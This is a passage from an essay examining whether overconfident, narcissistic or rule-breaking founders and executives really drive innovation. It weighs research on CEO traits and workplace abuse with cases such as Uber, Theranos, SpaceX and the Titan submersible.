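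The same trait harms other parts of the business. Malmendier and Tate found in earlier work that investors react worse to takeovers announced by overconfident chief executives. Hirshleifer and colleagues think such executives overestimate how well they can run a larger company. Overconfidence also makes investment depend more on how much cash the company has. Malmendier and Tate explain that an overconfident leader thinks the market undervalues the company, and so dislikes raising money from outsiders. Such a leader invests too much when the company has plenty of cash and may pass up good projects when it doesn't.

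Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) found in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* that overconfident executives were more likely to be promoted to CEO, and that mature, low-risk companies in need of a new strategy tended to pick them. Those companies then became more valuable and more efficient at innovating. But a board that hires a bold leader because it has already decided to change direction deserves some of the credit for what follows. Hirshleifer and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of matching by dropping recently appointed managers, and the link between overconfidence and innovation remained strong. This makes matching a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a company that wanted a bold leader ten years ago may still be unusual.

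### Do their companies do better?

A company with more patents does not necessarily perform better. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, combined 50 samples that compared chief executives' overconfidence with profits, growth or market value, and found an average correlation of 0.13. If both measures follow a bell curve, an executive in the more confident half has about a 54% chance of leading a company in the better-performing half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With the original options test, the correlation was only 0.07, though the difference between the tests could be due to chance.

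The results also varied a lot between settings. Miao and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.07 and 0.32, so in some settings overconfidence probably does slight harm. They give the example of Steve Jobs, who insisted that the Apple III have no fan or air vents so that it would run quietly. It overheated so badly that connections between its chips melted.

Larger reviews found effects in the same direction. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues, 2022) covered 199 studies and found that overconfidence was good for performance on average, partly because it led to more risk-taking. *Governance beyond borders* (Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depended heavily on conditions in the country, including how well its laws protected shareholders.

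Deshmukh, Goel and Howe (2021), in *When Do Optimistic CEOs Enhance Firm Value?*, report a far larger effect, with companies led by optimistic chief executives worth 17–23% more than others. But they counted chief executives as optimistic only if they had held an option worth at least double its purchase price, which can't happen unless the shares have doubled, so the measure tends to pick out successful companies. Deshmukh and colleagues knew of this problem, and many of their results held when they judged executives by what they had done with options in a previous job. Even so, 17–23% looks more like an upper limit than a best guess.

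Two theories help show when overconfidence is useful. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argued in 2001 that overconfident entrepreneurs explore where others would not, which costs them money but lets everyone else learn from what they find. Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor argued in 2008 that moderate overconfidence makes a company more valuable and extreme overconfidence makes it less so. The battery example follows the same pattern for society as a whole, which benefits most from a level of overconfidence that leaves the entrepreneur with nothing.

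### Why successful founders look reckless

A list of famous founders is more vivid than any of this evidence, but it would include many who seem to have ignored the odds even if recklessness made founders worse on average.

Take 100,000 careful founders and 100,000 reckless ones, and give each a score for how much good their company does after subtracting the harm. The careful founders average 0.5, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The reckless founders average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. Anyone choosing a founder at random should choose a careful one. But the number of founders who pass each score looks like this:

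| Score above | Careful founders | Reckless founders | Reckless per careful founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,900 | 30,900 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,700 | 15,900 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 620 | 6,700 | 11 |
| 4 | 23 | 2,300 | About 100 |

Founders who score above 4 are the ones who end up with biographies, and among them the reckless outnumber the careful by about 100 to 1. A writer who interviewed all of these founders would conclude that greatness requires recklessness. The failures are evidence against recklessness, but hardly anyone interviews them. About 15,900 reckless founders score below −2, compared with 620 careful ones.

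Harris's observation that every radically successful founder is "transgressive" could be accurate and still be a bad reason to look for transgressive founders, though it might be a good reason for an investor like him. If an investor shares in every positive score and somebody else absorbs the negative ones, the average reckless founder is worth 0.80 to the investor and the average careful founder 0.70. Other people's losses average 0.80 for reckless founders and 0.20 for careful ones. An investor who can lose only the original stake is in a somewhat similar position, and so may sincerely prefer founders who do more harm than good.

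These numbers are invented, and real overconfident executives seem to do slightly better than average. But the studies that found this also have a survivorship problem. Galasso and Simcoe's companies had all appeared at least four times on *Forbes* lists of the largest American companies, so an overconfident founder who went bankrupt in year three would not have been included. Their version of the options test also required the share price to have risen by 67%. Partly for that reason, they could not classify 323 of their 627 chief executives, some of whom may have been overconfident people whose companies did badly.

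Promotion can produce the same illusion inside a company. In Goel and Thakor's model, as Deshmukh and colleagues explain it, managers compete for the top job by running projects, and the board promotes whoever gets the best result. Overconfident managers underestimate risk and choose riskier projects. Most of these projects may fail, but the manager with the best result probably took a big risk, and the board can't easily tell whether that manager was skilled or lucky.

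The way around this is to assess people before anyone knows how they will turn out. Kaplan and colleagues came close by obtaining assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs, each based on a four-hour interview by a consulting firm, and tracing the 67 who later ran listed companies. Nine of the 67 went on to hold their stock options for too long, which the study treated as a sign of overconfidence. In the earlier interviews, those nine had scored lower than the others on general ability, creativity, analytical skill, keeping commitments and even moving fast. Nine people are too few to settle much, and all of them had reached the top, but as a group they don't look like difficult geniuses.

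## Selfishness, aggression and rule-breaking

A founder can wildly overrate a project and still treat people decently, so evidence that overconfidence helps doesn't show that bad character helps too. Anyone who wants to tolerate bullying or deceit for the sake of results needs to show that the behavior achieved something overconfidence alone would not have.

### Do disagreeable people get ahead?

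Power can make people behave worse, so a survey of today's bosses might find plenty of bullies even if bullying had never helped anyone get promoted. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, avoided this problem by measuring the personalities of students at American universities. About 14 years later, they asked how much power the same people had at work. They also registered their analysis plans in advance, which made them less free to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

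Their first study followed 457 people and measured power by combining influence over decisions, control over subordinates and rank. Students who were one standard deviation more extraverted than average later scored about 0.25 of a standard deviation higher on power. The figure for disagreeableness was 0.045, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14, so any advantage was small at best. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. Disagreeableness brought no clear advantage even in harsh, political workplaces.

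The second study followed another 214 people, and 540 of their co-workers also described how they behaved. People who intimidated others had somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21), but the link was stronger for people who helped and cared about others (0.36) and for people who were good at their jobs (0.45). Disagreeable people intimidated more and helped less, and the two effects on their power roughly cancelled out. This may explain why so many people believe that nastiness works, since it is easier to notice a bully getting his way in a meeting than colleagues no longer doing him favours.

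The result should only partly comfort critics of nasty leaders, because it also means that organisations were not weeding them out. Gaining power at work is also different from innovating. Someone can rise to run a large department without producing anything new, while a founder starts at the top. The first study also left out anyone in an organisation with fewer than five people, which would exclude many founders in their early years.

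Hunter and Cushenbery (2014), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, studied ideas directly in laboratory studies of 201 and 291 people. They found that disagreeable people were generally no more likely to have original ideas, but that a combative manner may help to get an idea heard and used, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed*. In the second study, when researchers' accomplices posing as participants were supportive and creative, disagreeable people came up with less creative proposals. The British Psychological Society cautions that the participants were students and that the benefits of disagreeableness appeared over a very short time.

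If aggression helps mainly by overcoming colleagues' resistance to new ideas, a company could get the same benefit by listening more carefully to its quieter staff. But listening to staff won't help a founder overcome resistance from outside the company, such as from a taxi regulator, so aggression may be more useful against outsiders.

### Narcissism and how to measure it

Narcissistic chief executives seem to encourage innovation, but their companies may not gain overall. Kraft (2022), in *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism*, combined 68 studies and found that narcissism can improve a company's performance by stimulating innovation, but that harm from the same executives' other actions probably cancelled out the gain. Where chief executives had more freedom, the benefits from innovation grew but the harm grew faster, and performance suffered overall. This counts against the advice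 to leave a brilliant founder alone. Kraft also found that narcissistic women pursued less innovation than narcissistic men, but their other actions helped their companies.

Kraft's results concern the company's own performance. Society could still benefit overall if shareholders bear most of the harm while everyone shares in the innovation, as it can when an overconfident entrepreneur spends too long searching for a better battery.

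These studies may not have measured narcissism, though. Chief executives rarely agree to fill in personality questionnaires, so researchers look for signs of narcissism in public documents. One widely used index combines measures such as how prominent the chief executive's photograph is in the annual report, how prominently press releases mention them, and how much more they are paid than the next-highest-paid executive. Other researchers measure the size of the chief executive's signature, on the theory that narcissists sign their names larger.

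All of these could have other explanations. A designer may have chosen the photograph, the board sets the pay, and some people have large handwriting. A good year might also lead a chief executive to choose a bigger photograph, in which case success would be causing the apparent narcissism.

Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová (2026) combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the link between chief executives' narcissism and company performance depended strongly on how narcissism was measured. The link was often weak or even negative when executives described themselves, and slightly positive when other people rated them. The index and signature size gave mixed results and may reflect something other than narcissism. In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, published by the Prague University of Economics and Business, Kubíček says that the available data cannot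 clearly show whether narcissistic leaders help or harm their companies. Kraft's finding about innovation is therefore plausible but not established. Combining 68 studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct an error that many of them share.

Gerstner, König and colleagues (2013), in *CEO Narcissism, Audience Engagement, and Organizational Adoption of Technological Discontinuities*, studied how large drug companies responded to biotechnology between 1980 and 2008. This is closer to the first premise, because an established company that adopts a new technology early can speed up its spread. Companies with narcissistic chief executives moved more aggressively into biotechnology, for example by buying biotech firms. But they did so only when outside interest was high, as Harvard Business Review (2013) reported. When interest was low, narcissistic executives were no bolder than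 anyone else. (In a correction, Gerstner and colleagues (2015) acknowledged several statistical errors but said the results of their main tests had not changed.)

An executive who wants an audience will presumably adopt whichever technology is in fashion. Biotechnology turned out to be enormously useful, but the same executive might have rushed into a useless technology if it had attracted enough attention. That executive is also unlikely to help with an important technology that nobody has noticed yet, even though such technologies offer the best chance of a long head start.

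Asad and Steinberg, in *Do narcissistic CEOs really foster radical innovation?*, found that narcissistic chief executives tend to favour a company's existing business over exploring new ones. They advise boards not to be misled by a few radical flagship projects and to be especially wary of this tendency when profits are already good. Narcissism may also bring legal costs, since O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018), in *See You in Court*, linked it to more lawsuits.

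### Teenage rule-breakers

The best evidence in favour of rule-breakers comes from a survey that followed thousands of Americans from their teens or early twenties into middle age. In 1980 the participants answered questions about fighting, shoplifting, drugs, robbery and trouble with the police. In *Smart and Illicit*, Levine and Rubinstein (2016) turned 20 of these questions into an index of illicit activity and looked at who later went into business.

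They separated owners of incorporated businesses from other self-employed people, such as carpenters and truck drivers. Incorporation limits an owner's losses, which makes it attractive for large, risky investments. As youths, the incorporated owners had scored 0.2 of a standard deviation higher on the illicit index than people who went on to work for a salary. They were also twice as likely to say they had taken something by force. The people most likely to become incorporated owners had combined illicit activity with high scores on an aptitude test. When they started incorporated businesses, their earnings rose more than other people's.

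Among very intelligent people, only those who had broken rules tended to start businesses in industries that demanded a lot of analytical skill. This suggests that intelligence alone does not explain who starts such businesses.

The effect is modest, however. Levine and Rubinstein compare an average person with someone at the 75th percentile for aptitude and a quarter of a standard deviation above average for illicit activity. The second person's odds of becoming an incorporated owner rather than an employee are 6.6% higher. If 5% of average people became incorporated owners, about 5.3% of people like the second would. Coming from a rich family rather than a poor one, roughly the 90th percentile of income rather than the 10th, raised the odds by more than 55%, although that comparison spans a much wider gap.

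Levine and Rubinstein do not claim that misbehaviour caused anyone's success. They quote Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who hacked telephone systems when he was young and thinks that misbehaviour is responsible for creative thought, but their data support only a correlation. Few people would call Wozniak a ruthless tycoon, either. A teenager who shoplifts may simply care less about convention, and could become an adult who ignores bad advice without deceiving anyone. The study also measures earnings, not innovation, and the typical incorporated business had two employees when its owner started running it full-time.

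### How breaking rules saves time

The essay *Why Tech Companies Are Bad* offers an explanation of why successful start-ups so often break rules. Start-ups race each other, and the first to reach a market can close it to the rest. Operating in a legal grey area is faster than waiting for permission, but more likely to destroy the company. A single company that takes a risk with a 1% chance of survival will almost certainly fail, but if 100 companies take such risks, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives, and the survivor will probably beat any careful rival.

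Suppose a careful company would launch a useful service in five years, and 100 reckless ones each have a 1% chance of launching it in three. On average, the public gets the service about 1.3 years sooner, but roughly 99 of the reckless companies fail, and they may do damage along the way. With only one reckless company, the average gain is about a week. Many reckless founders together can therefore speed up a technology even though each of them is very unlikely to. Because of survivorship bias, the winner's success will again look like proof that recklessness works.

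The essay, less convincingly, counts a toxic culture as another way of moving fast. Skipping a permit saves a company months of waiting, but ignoring sexual harassment seems to save it only the cost of a proper human resources department. On the podcast Capitalisn't, Mike Isaac said that Kalanick resisted the normal processes of a large company because he never wanted Uber to feel like one. Isaac thought this was probably a mistake by a chief executive who was inexperienced or unwilling to accept what running a big company involved.

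Uber's fights with regulators fit the essay's explanation better. Isaac said many founders believe they can't displace established companies without bending or breaking rules. He recalled Uber's argument that it was doing nothing illegal because no law covered ride-sharing. By launching before the legal dispute was settled, Uber could recruit drivers and passengers while a more cautious company was still applying for a licence.

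But Lyft and Sidecar broke the rules in San Francisco before Uber did, so opening up the market did not depend on Kalanick. His more notorious tactics need a separate defence. Greyball and the kill switch may have kept cars running in cities that would otherwise have stopped them, so some passengers presumably benefited. The cancelled Lyft rides only wasted drivers' time and made a rival look unreliable.

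### New value, or other people's money?

Kate Waldock, an economist who co-hosted Capitalisn't, pointed out that a company can make money for its shareholders by creating something better, or by flouting regulations and hurting workers. Both can look like success to an investor, and even to a customer. Suppose a taxi ride costs $20 and the same trip with a new app costs $12. The passenger saves $8, which might come from four places:

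| Why the ride is cheaper | Saving | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| The app finds drivers their next passenger sooner | $2 | Nobody |
| Drivers don't need a scarce taxi licence | $2 | People who own licences |
| The company skips insurance and safety checks | $2 | Anyone hurt as a result |
| Investors subsidise the fare | $2 | Investors |

In this invented example, only $2 of the $8 is clearly new value. The other $6 comes at other people's expense, and a taxi company that paid for its licences and insurance loses customers partly because it obeyed the law. The benefit could be larger than $2, because when rides are cheaper, people take trips they would otherwise have skipped. And if the licensing rules would have kept the app from operating at all, breaking them also made that $2 of new value possible.

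Whether breaking a rule is beneficial depends on what the rule does. A cap on the number of taxis may mainly protect existing taxi owners, and passengers can gain a lot when somebody ignores it. But skipping insurance just shifts the cost of a crash to the victim. Uber's success doesn't justify breaking every rule it broke, and the taxi rules weren't necessarily good just because some of Uber's conduct was bad.

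Luigi Zingales, Waldock's co-host and an economist at the University of Chicago, thought other founders would learn from Uber to break any law they can and patch things up once they succeed. If enough of them do, even a company that would rather obey the rules may feel it has to break them too.

### Theranos and the cost of lying

Deception is harder to defend than breaking a bad rule. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick. Investors put in more than $700 million and valued the company at about $9 billion. But its own machine could perform only a small number of tests, and Theranos ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' equipment. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

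Holmes may well have believed that the machine would work one day. Such confidence can attract money to a project that cautious people would ignore, and sometimes that is useful. If she had told investors what she believed and shown them what the machine could do at the time, they could have judged the risk for themselves. Investors can't do that when they are told that the technology already works.

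Suppose two start-ups are competing for the same $100 million. One has a 10% chance of developing a blood test worth $3 billion, so it will produce $300 million of value on average. The other has a 1% chance of developing an equally valuable test, for an average of $30 million, but its founder sincerely thinks the chance is 30%. Investors can look at her results, decide that she is too optimistic and fund her rival. If she fakes the results, they may fund her instead, and the world loses $270 million of value on average, partly at the expense of patients who have never heard of either company.

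A founder whose machine doesn't work has much more to gain from a fake demonstration than a founder who can show a working one. If investors tolerate lies, we should expect more money to go to weaker projects. Investors will also have less reason to believe the next honest founder with good results. Lying will not always favour the worse project, because investors can be too cautious, and a lie might occasionally win money for an idea that deserved it.

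Founders sometimes defend such behavior as "fake it till you make it". It worked for the founder in Harris's example, who sold features before they existed. But a false test result may do more harm than a software feature that arrives a month late, because a patient may change their treatment the same day. *Why Tech Companies Are Bad* says that founders in a hurry will always "accidentally build Theranos". They might promise too much by accident, but the jury in Holmes's trial found that she had intended to defraud people.

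### Six kinds of founder

Successful founders differ in personality, which suggests that success does not require one particular kind of difficult person. *The Science of Startups* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used software to infer founders' personalities from their Twitter accounts and compared them with the outcomes of 26,781 start-ups. It identified six types of founder: fighters, operators, accomplishers, leaders, engineers and developers. Start-ups counted as successful if they bought another company, were bought by one or listed on a stock exchange. Those that combined a "hipster" who was good at design, a "hacker" who could build the product and a "hustler" who could sell it were twice as likely to succeed.

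Founders were more adventurous, more energetic and less modest than employees. Psychologists treat modesty as part of agreeableness, so this slightly supports the view that founders need big egos. But enjoying attention is very different from deceiving or exploiting people, and founders may sound immodest on Twitter because promoting their companies is their job. The founders in the comparison had also already raised venture capital, so it is better evidence of who becomes a funded founder than of why some funded founders do better than others. Broad personality traits generally have only small to moderate links with how start-ups perform, according to *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (2026).

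Some of the advantage of mixed teams may come from their size. McCarthy and colleagues found that larger teams also did better, and a team with three kinds of founder will usually be larger than a team with one. Still, a start-up that needs somebody pushy to win over customers can pair that person with a careful engineer, as long as the engineer is willing to stay. The disagreeable people in Anderson and colleagues' study gave their colleagues less help, so they might find it harder to keep such an engineer.

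## What happens to the people who follow such leaders

The third premise is that reckless leaders do more good than harm. Much of the harm falls on their own followers. These followers chose to take part, and some gain a lot from it. But an investor can spread money over dozens of companies, while an employee has one job at a time and a passenger in an experimental vehicle can die.

### Working for a bad boss

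*Consequences of abusive supervision* (Zhang and Liao, 2015) combined 119 samples covering 35,239 people and found that abuse by a supervisor was associated with differences in employees' attitudes, wellbeing, performance and family life. QIC-WD (2023), an American centre that studies the child-welfare workforce, summarised several such reviews and described the links between abuse and exhaustion, dissatisfaction and wanting to leave as moderate. It says nobody knows whether abused employees actually leave more often.

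Abuse may not have caused all of this, because some employees may have been misbehaving before their boss became abusive. *Are Bad Leaders Indeed Bad for Employees* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) combined 104 studies of 30,314 people that took measurements at different times. Employees with destructive bosses later had worse attitudes and behaviour. But after accounting for employees' initial behaviour, a destructive boss no longer clearly predicted later misbehaviour, while misbehaviour did predict a destructive boss. So some bosses may be reacting to trouble as well as causing it, which doesn't excuse the abuse. This stricter test looked only at misbehaviour, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for the links with exhaustion or dissatisfaction.

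A defender might reply that people join start-ups for the pressure. Na, Lu and colleagues studied team leaders in Chinese high-tech start-ups in *How challenge demands affect employee innovative behavior* (2026). Employees who faced more "challenge demands", such as heavy workloads and tight deadlines, behaved more innovatively. When leaders scored high on the dark triad, the pressure directly produced less innovation. But those leaders also fostered an entrepreneurial culture, which helped employees turn pressure into new ideas.

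Macquarie University's *Why some of the most successful startup founders are ‘a bit toxic’* (2026) says the overall effect of such leaders on innovation can still be negative. Its headline goes well beyond the research, which studied team leaders rather than founders and measured employees' behavior rather than their companies' success. A leader who could build the same culture without the manipulation would presumably do better.

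Bad conduct also seems to spread. *Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015) followed 58,542 hourly paid workers in customer service and similar jobs at 11 companies. It classed workers as toxic if their employer fired them for serious misconduct, such as fraud, violence or sexual harassment. About one in twenty were. A worker whose exposure to toxic teammates was one standard deviation higher had a 46% greater risk of being fired for such misconduct.

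Toxic workers were faster than their colleagues, which may be why employers kept them. Employers still did better without them. Housman and Minor estimate that avoiding one toxic worker saved an employer $12,489 on replacing colleagues who left, while hiring someone in the top 1% for productivity saved at most $5,303.

We can't apply these figures to founders. A star in a call centre saves an employer a few thousand dollars, but a founder might add hundreds of millions to a company's value, enough to pay for a lot of staff turnover. The contagion probably spreads under founders too, and may be worse, because far more people watch what a founder does. Catherine Hicks, a consultant quoted in LeadDev's *The brilliant jerk is back* (2025), thinks a difficult genius can occasionally be useful if someone in leadership reins them in, but nobody can rein in a founder who controls the board.

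### Injuries at SpaceX

One windy night in June 2014, workers at a SpaceX site in Texas needed to move some foam insulation but had no straps to hold it down. Lonnie LeBlanc, who was fairly new, offered to sit on it. After the truck drove off, a gust blew him and the insulation off the trailer, killing him. SpaceX acknowledged the problems to the federal safety regulator, which told the company to make seven specific improvements.

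Reuters' *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars* (2023) opens with LeBlanc's death and documents at least 600 injuries at the company since 2014, including crushed limbs and amputations. GadgetBlog's *SpaceX workers face above-average injury rates as Musk prioritizes Mars over safety* reports that the Brownsville, Texas, site had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with an industry average of 0.8. If those rates held for five years and everyone faced the same risk, about 22% of workers at Brownsville would be injured at least once, compared with 4% at the industry average rate. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since SpaceX was building a launch site there as well as rockets, and construction is dangerous work.

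Current and former employees blamed the injuries at SpaceX on Musk's aggressive deadlines and dislike of bureaucracy. They may be right that some of the injuries came from moving fast, and anyone who thinks SpaceX gave the world reusable rockets ten years early could argue that the speed was worth those injuries. But that argument can't justify LeBlanc's death. Straps cost a few dollars and take minutes to fasten, so going without them didn't make reusable rockets arrive any sooner.

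### Why followers stay

Many people who work for such leaders would object to being called victims. SpaceX's share price rose more than twentyfold between early 2015 and the end of 2024, so an engineer who received $50,000 of stock at the start and kept it had over $1 million by the end. Debi Coleman, who worked on the original Macintosh computer, told Steve Jobs's biographer that Jobs shouted insults in meetings and that she felt extraordinarily lucky to have worked with him. At Uber, 1,000 employees petitioned for Kalanick's return, and they knew him better than most of his critics did.

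People who were miserable probably left sooner and signed fewer petitions, so this testimony overstates how happy followers were. Still, Coleman can judge better than anyone else whether her years at Apple were worth it. An experiment by Barbora Nevicka and three colleagues in Amsterdam showed that followers' loyalty is weaker evidence that a leader is good at the job.

In *Reality at Odds With Perceptions* (2011), they put 150 students into groups of three, made one member of each group the leader at random, and asked the groups to choose the best of three candidates for a job as a secret agent. Each candidate had 15 traits, such as being able to fly an F-16. But each student saw only nine of them, and the researchers had divided up the information so that the worst candidate looked best to everyone:

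| Candidate | What each student saw | What the group knew in total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad | 9 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad |
| B | 6 good, 1 neutral, 2 bad | 6 good, 3 neutral, 6 bad |
| C | 4 good, 2 neutral, 3 bad | 6 good, 6 neutral, 3 bad |

A group could discover that candidate A was the best choice only by pooling what its members knew. The leaders had also filled in a questionnaire on narcissism. For each standard deviation higher a leader scored, the group rated the leader 0.39 standard deviations more effective but shared 0.32 standard deviations less of the information that only one member had. Groups with more narcissistic leaders were also more likely to pick the wrong candidate, apparently because they shared less information.

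The experiment suggests how people can be sincerely loyal to a leader who is making their decisions worse. Group members saw the leader taking charge but couldn't see the facts that nobody had mentioned. Oddly, they rated the leader highly even though they noticed that the group had exchanged information poorly.

The experiment had only 50 groups, and the effect on decisions was barely statistically significant. The students were also strangers, and people tend to like narcissists less as they get to know them. So the experiment explains why someone would join such a leader better than why they would stay for ten years. In a real company, bad decisions eventually show up in the results, but by then some of the people who could have prevented them may have stopped speaking up. *Why narcissistic bosses are bad for business* (Recouvreur, 2025) describes research in which narcissistic chief executives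 weakened middle managers' sense of belonging, and top executives depend on those managers to learn what is going on.

### What investors gain and lose

Investors can tolerate far more recklessness than employees can. Suppose every start-up run by a gambler has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the money invested, and otherwise returns nothing. An investor who splits a fund evenly between 50 of them gets back 2.5 times the money on average and has only an 8% chance of losing it all. An engineer who works for ten of them over her career, taking part of her pay in shares each time, has a 60% chance that all her shares will end up worthless.

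Investors can also profit from a reckless founder and then remove him. Benchmark, an early backer of Uber, led the campaign to force Kalanick out in 2017 and held a stake worth billions of dollars when the company went public two years later. Theranos's investors could not do the same, because the company had little value left by the time they learned what Holmes had done.

There isn't much systematic evidence on what investors earn from reckless founders. There is more on founders who keep control, which matters because a founder in control is hard to stop. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, used surveys of 6,130 American start-ups. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point lower went with a valuation 17–22% higher. At those rates, a company with no points would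 be valued at roughly $14–15 million, compared with $10 million for a similar company with both.

Wasserman's explanation is that the best investors, co-founders and managers want a say in return for joining, so founders who refuse to share power have to do without them. His example is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats. They replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted he could never have done as well.

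However, success might also cause founders to lose control. A company that is taking off raises more money, and its new investors ask for board seats. Wasserman got the 17% figure by following the same companies over time, which rules out that some were better from the start. But growth could still have caused both the loss of control and the higher valuation. A higher valuation also doesn't mean a higher return, since new investors who pay 20% more for a company worth 20% more gain nothing. They may even pay extra for the power to fire the founder.

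Cirne kept control of his next company, New Relic, took it public as chief executive and later handed over the job. The company sold for $6.5 billion in 2023. This fits another of Wasserman's findings, that founders who had started a company before tended to keep more control and have more valuable companies.

Wasserman also found that founder control had no clear effect in companies up to two years old, but a significant negative effect from the third year on. An investor might reasonably leave a founder in charge at first and insist on the power to replace them later. Replacing them is also risky, as strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* points out, because the loss of a charismatic founder can make other investors nervous.

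### The Titan submersible

Customers usually know less about a company than its employees or investors do, and for passengers on the submersible Titan this was fatal. The vessel, owned by OceanGate, imploded on 18 June 2023 during a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush, and the four people with him. Some passengers had paid as much as $250,000 for a place.

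Coast Guard investigators concluded that the deaths aboard Titan were preventable and mainly blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the submersible had repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Rush would probably have faced criminal charges had he lived. An OceanGate spokesperson offered condolences to the families and said the company had wound down and was cooperating with the investigation, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

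OceanGate's treatment of its staff made its passengers less safe. According to CBS News, the Coast Guard found that the company fired senior employees, and let others fear being fired, to discourage people from raising safety concerns. In 2018 its former director of marine operations complained to the federal safety regulator that he had lost his job for questioning how OceanGate was developing and testing the first Titan hull. OceanGate sued him, alleging that he broke a confidentiality agreement. After that, passengers would have struggled to find an employee willing to speak frankly about the hull.

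Rush probably believed in the Titan, since he kept diving in it. But the Coast Guard found that his company had played down, ignored and falsified safety information. Like Holmes, he could have been sincere about the technology's future while his company misled people about the evidence.

### What followers can consent to

Titan's passengers accepted some risk when they signed a waiver that mentioned death several times and stated that no regulator had certified the vessel. But the Coast Guard found that Rush had misled paying passengers about the safety margins and the testing, according to 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. Paul-Henri Nargeolet, who died on board, had dived to the *Titanic* dozens of times and surely knew that deep dives are dangerous. Otago Daily Times' *Scathing report finds Titan sub disaster was preventable* quotes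 his daughter as saying he didn't know about OceanGate's failings.

A follower whom the leader deceives about a risk is, to that extent, in the same position as an outsider who never agreed to it. Suppose a passenger would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying to see the *Titanic* but would refuse a 1 in 50 chance. If the operator tells her the chance is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 50, she has consented to only a twentieth of the danger. She never agreed to the rest, just as a pedestrian never agrees to share a crossing with an untested self-driving car.

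Sometimes the leader doesn't know the risk either. Titan carried sensors that measured strain in the hull and detected sounds of damage. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) found that OceanGate had analysed the readings wrongly, and so didn't realise that a dive in July 2022 had damaged the hull. OceanGate therefore couldn't have warned passengers about this damage, but it could have told them that outside experts had not checked its methods and that some of its own staff had doubted them.

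Nobody knows all the risks of a new vehicle or company, so it would be unreasonable to demand that followers do. Adults are free to take risks such as climbing Everest. If the leader says honestly "we don't know whether this will hold", a passenger can consent to that uncertainty. Consent fails when the leader hides something that would change the follower's mind, or punishes people who might reveal it. Independent certification would have helped Titan's passengers because it would have given them information that Rush didn't control.

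Employees also learn more about the job after they join. An engineer may accept a job on honest terms and discover in her second year that the product is dangerous. Start-up shares typically take four years to earn in full, so she could lose half of them by leaving. The alternatives people have matter too. LeBlanc volunteered to sit on the insulation, but the company had provided nothing to tie it down, and his only alternative was to leave the job undone.

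### The eight who left Shockley

Followers sometimes do more for a technology by leaving. William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor, the electronic switch that modern computers depend on, and opened a laboratory in California to make silicon transistors. He was excellent at spotting talent, and his recruits included Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore and Jean Hoerni.

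Shockley was a dreadful manager. When a secretary cut her hand, he suspected sabotage and wanted his staff to take lie-detector tests. He asked former colleagues to check his researchers' results, and shifted effort from the transistor to a different device that proved very hard to manufacture. In 1957 a group of employees asked Arnold Beckman, whose company funded the laboratory, to put somebody else in charge. Beckman hesitated, then backed Shockley. Eight of the employees, including Noyce, Moore and Hoerni, left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor.

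Within two years Hoerni had developed a way to protect the surface of a silicon chip during manufacture, and Noyce had used it to design an integrated circuit that factories could mass-produce. Jack Kilby's version, built a few months earlier, needed wires attached by hand. Shockley's laboratory never made a profit. Noyce and Moore later founded Intel.

Shockley deserves some of the credit, because he brought the eight together and they might never have met otherwise. But they did their best work after they stopped tolerating him. Beckman kept him on, presumably because a Nobel laureate seemed impossible to replace, and lost the eight, who turned out to matter more.

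We can learn little about recklessness from this case, since Shockley was paranoid and overbearing rather than careless with other people's safety. The eight could also leave more easily than most employees can. They found a backer willing to pay for a new laboratory, and they could open it a few miles away because California does not generally enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic benefited from the same law but needed far more money.

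## When speed harms outsiders

The engineers who distrusted William Shockley could leave his laboratory, but people who breathe the exhaust from a company's product often can't avoid it, and they don't get shares in the company. These outsiders are easy to forget when someone credits a founder with "progress", because the word can refer to how soon a technology arrives, how good it is or whom it benefits. A leader may bring forward by years a technology that is worse than the one people would otherwise have used, and even a good technology can hurt people who gain nothing from it.

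### What innovators keep

The best evidence for defenders of bold founders comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. At that rate, an innovator who makes $1 billion has created about $45 billion of value, so tolerating even a very unpleasant one could seem worthwhile.

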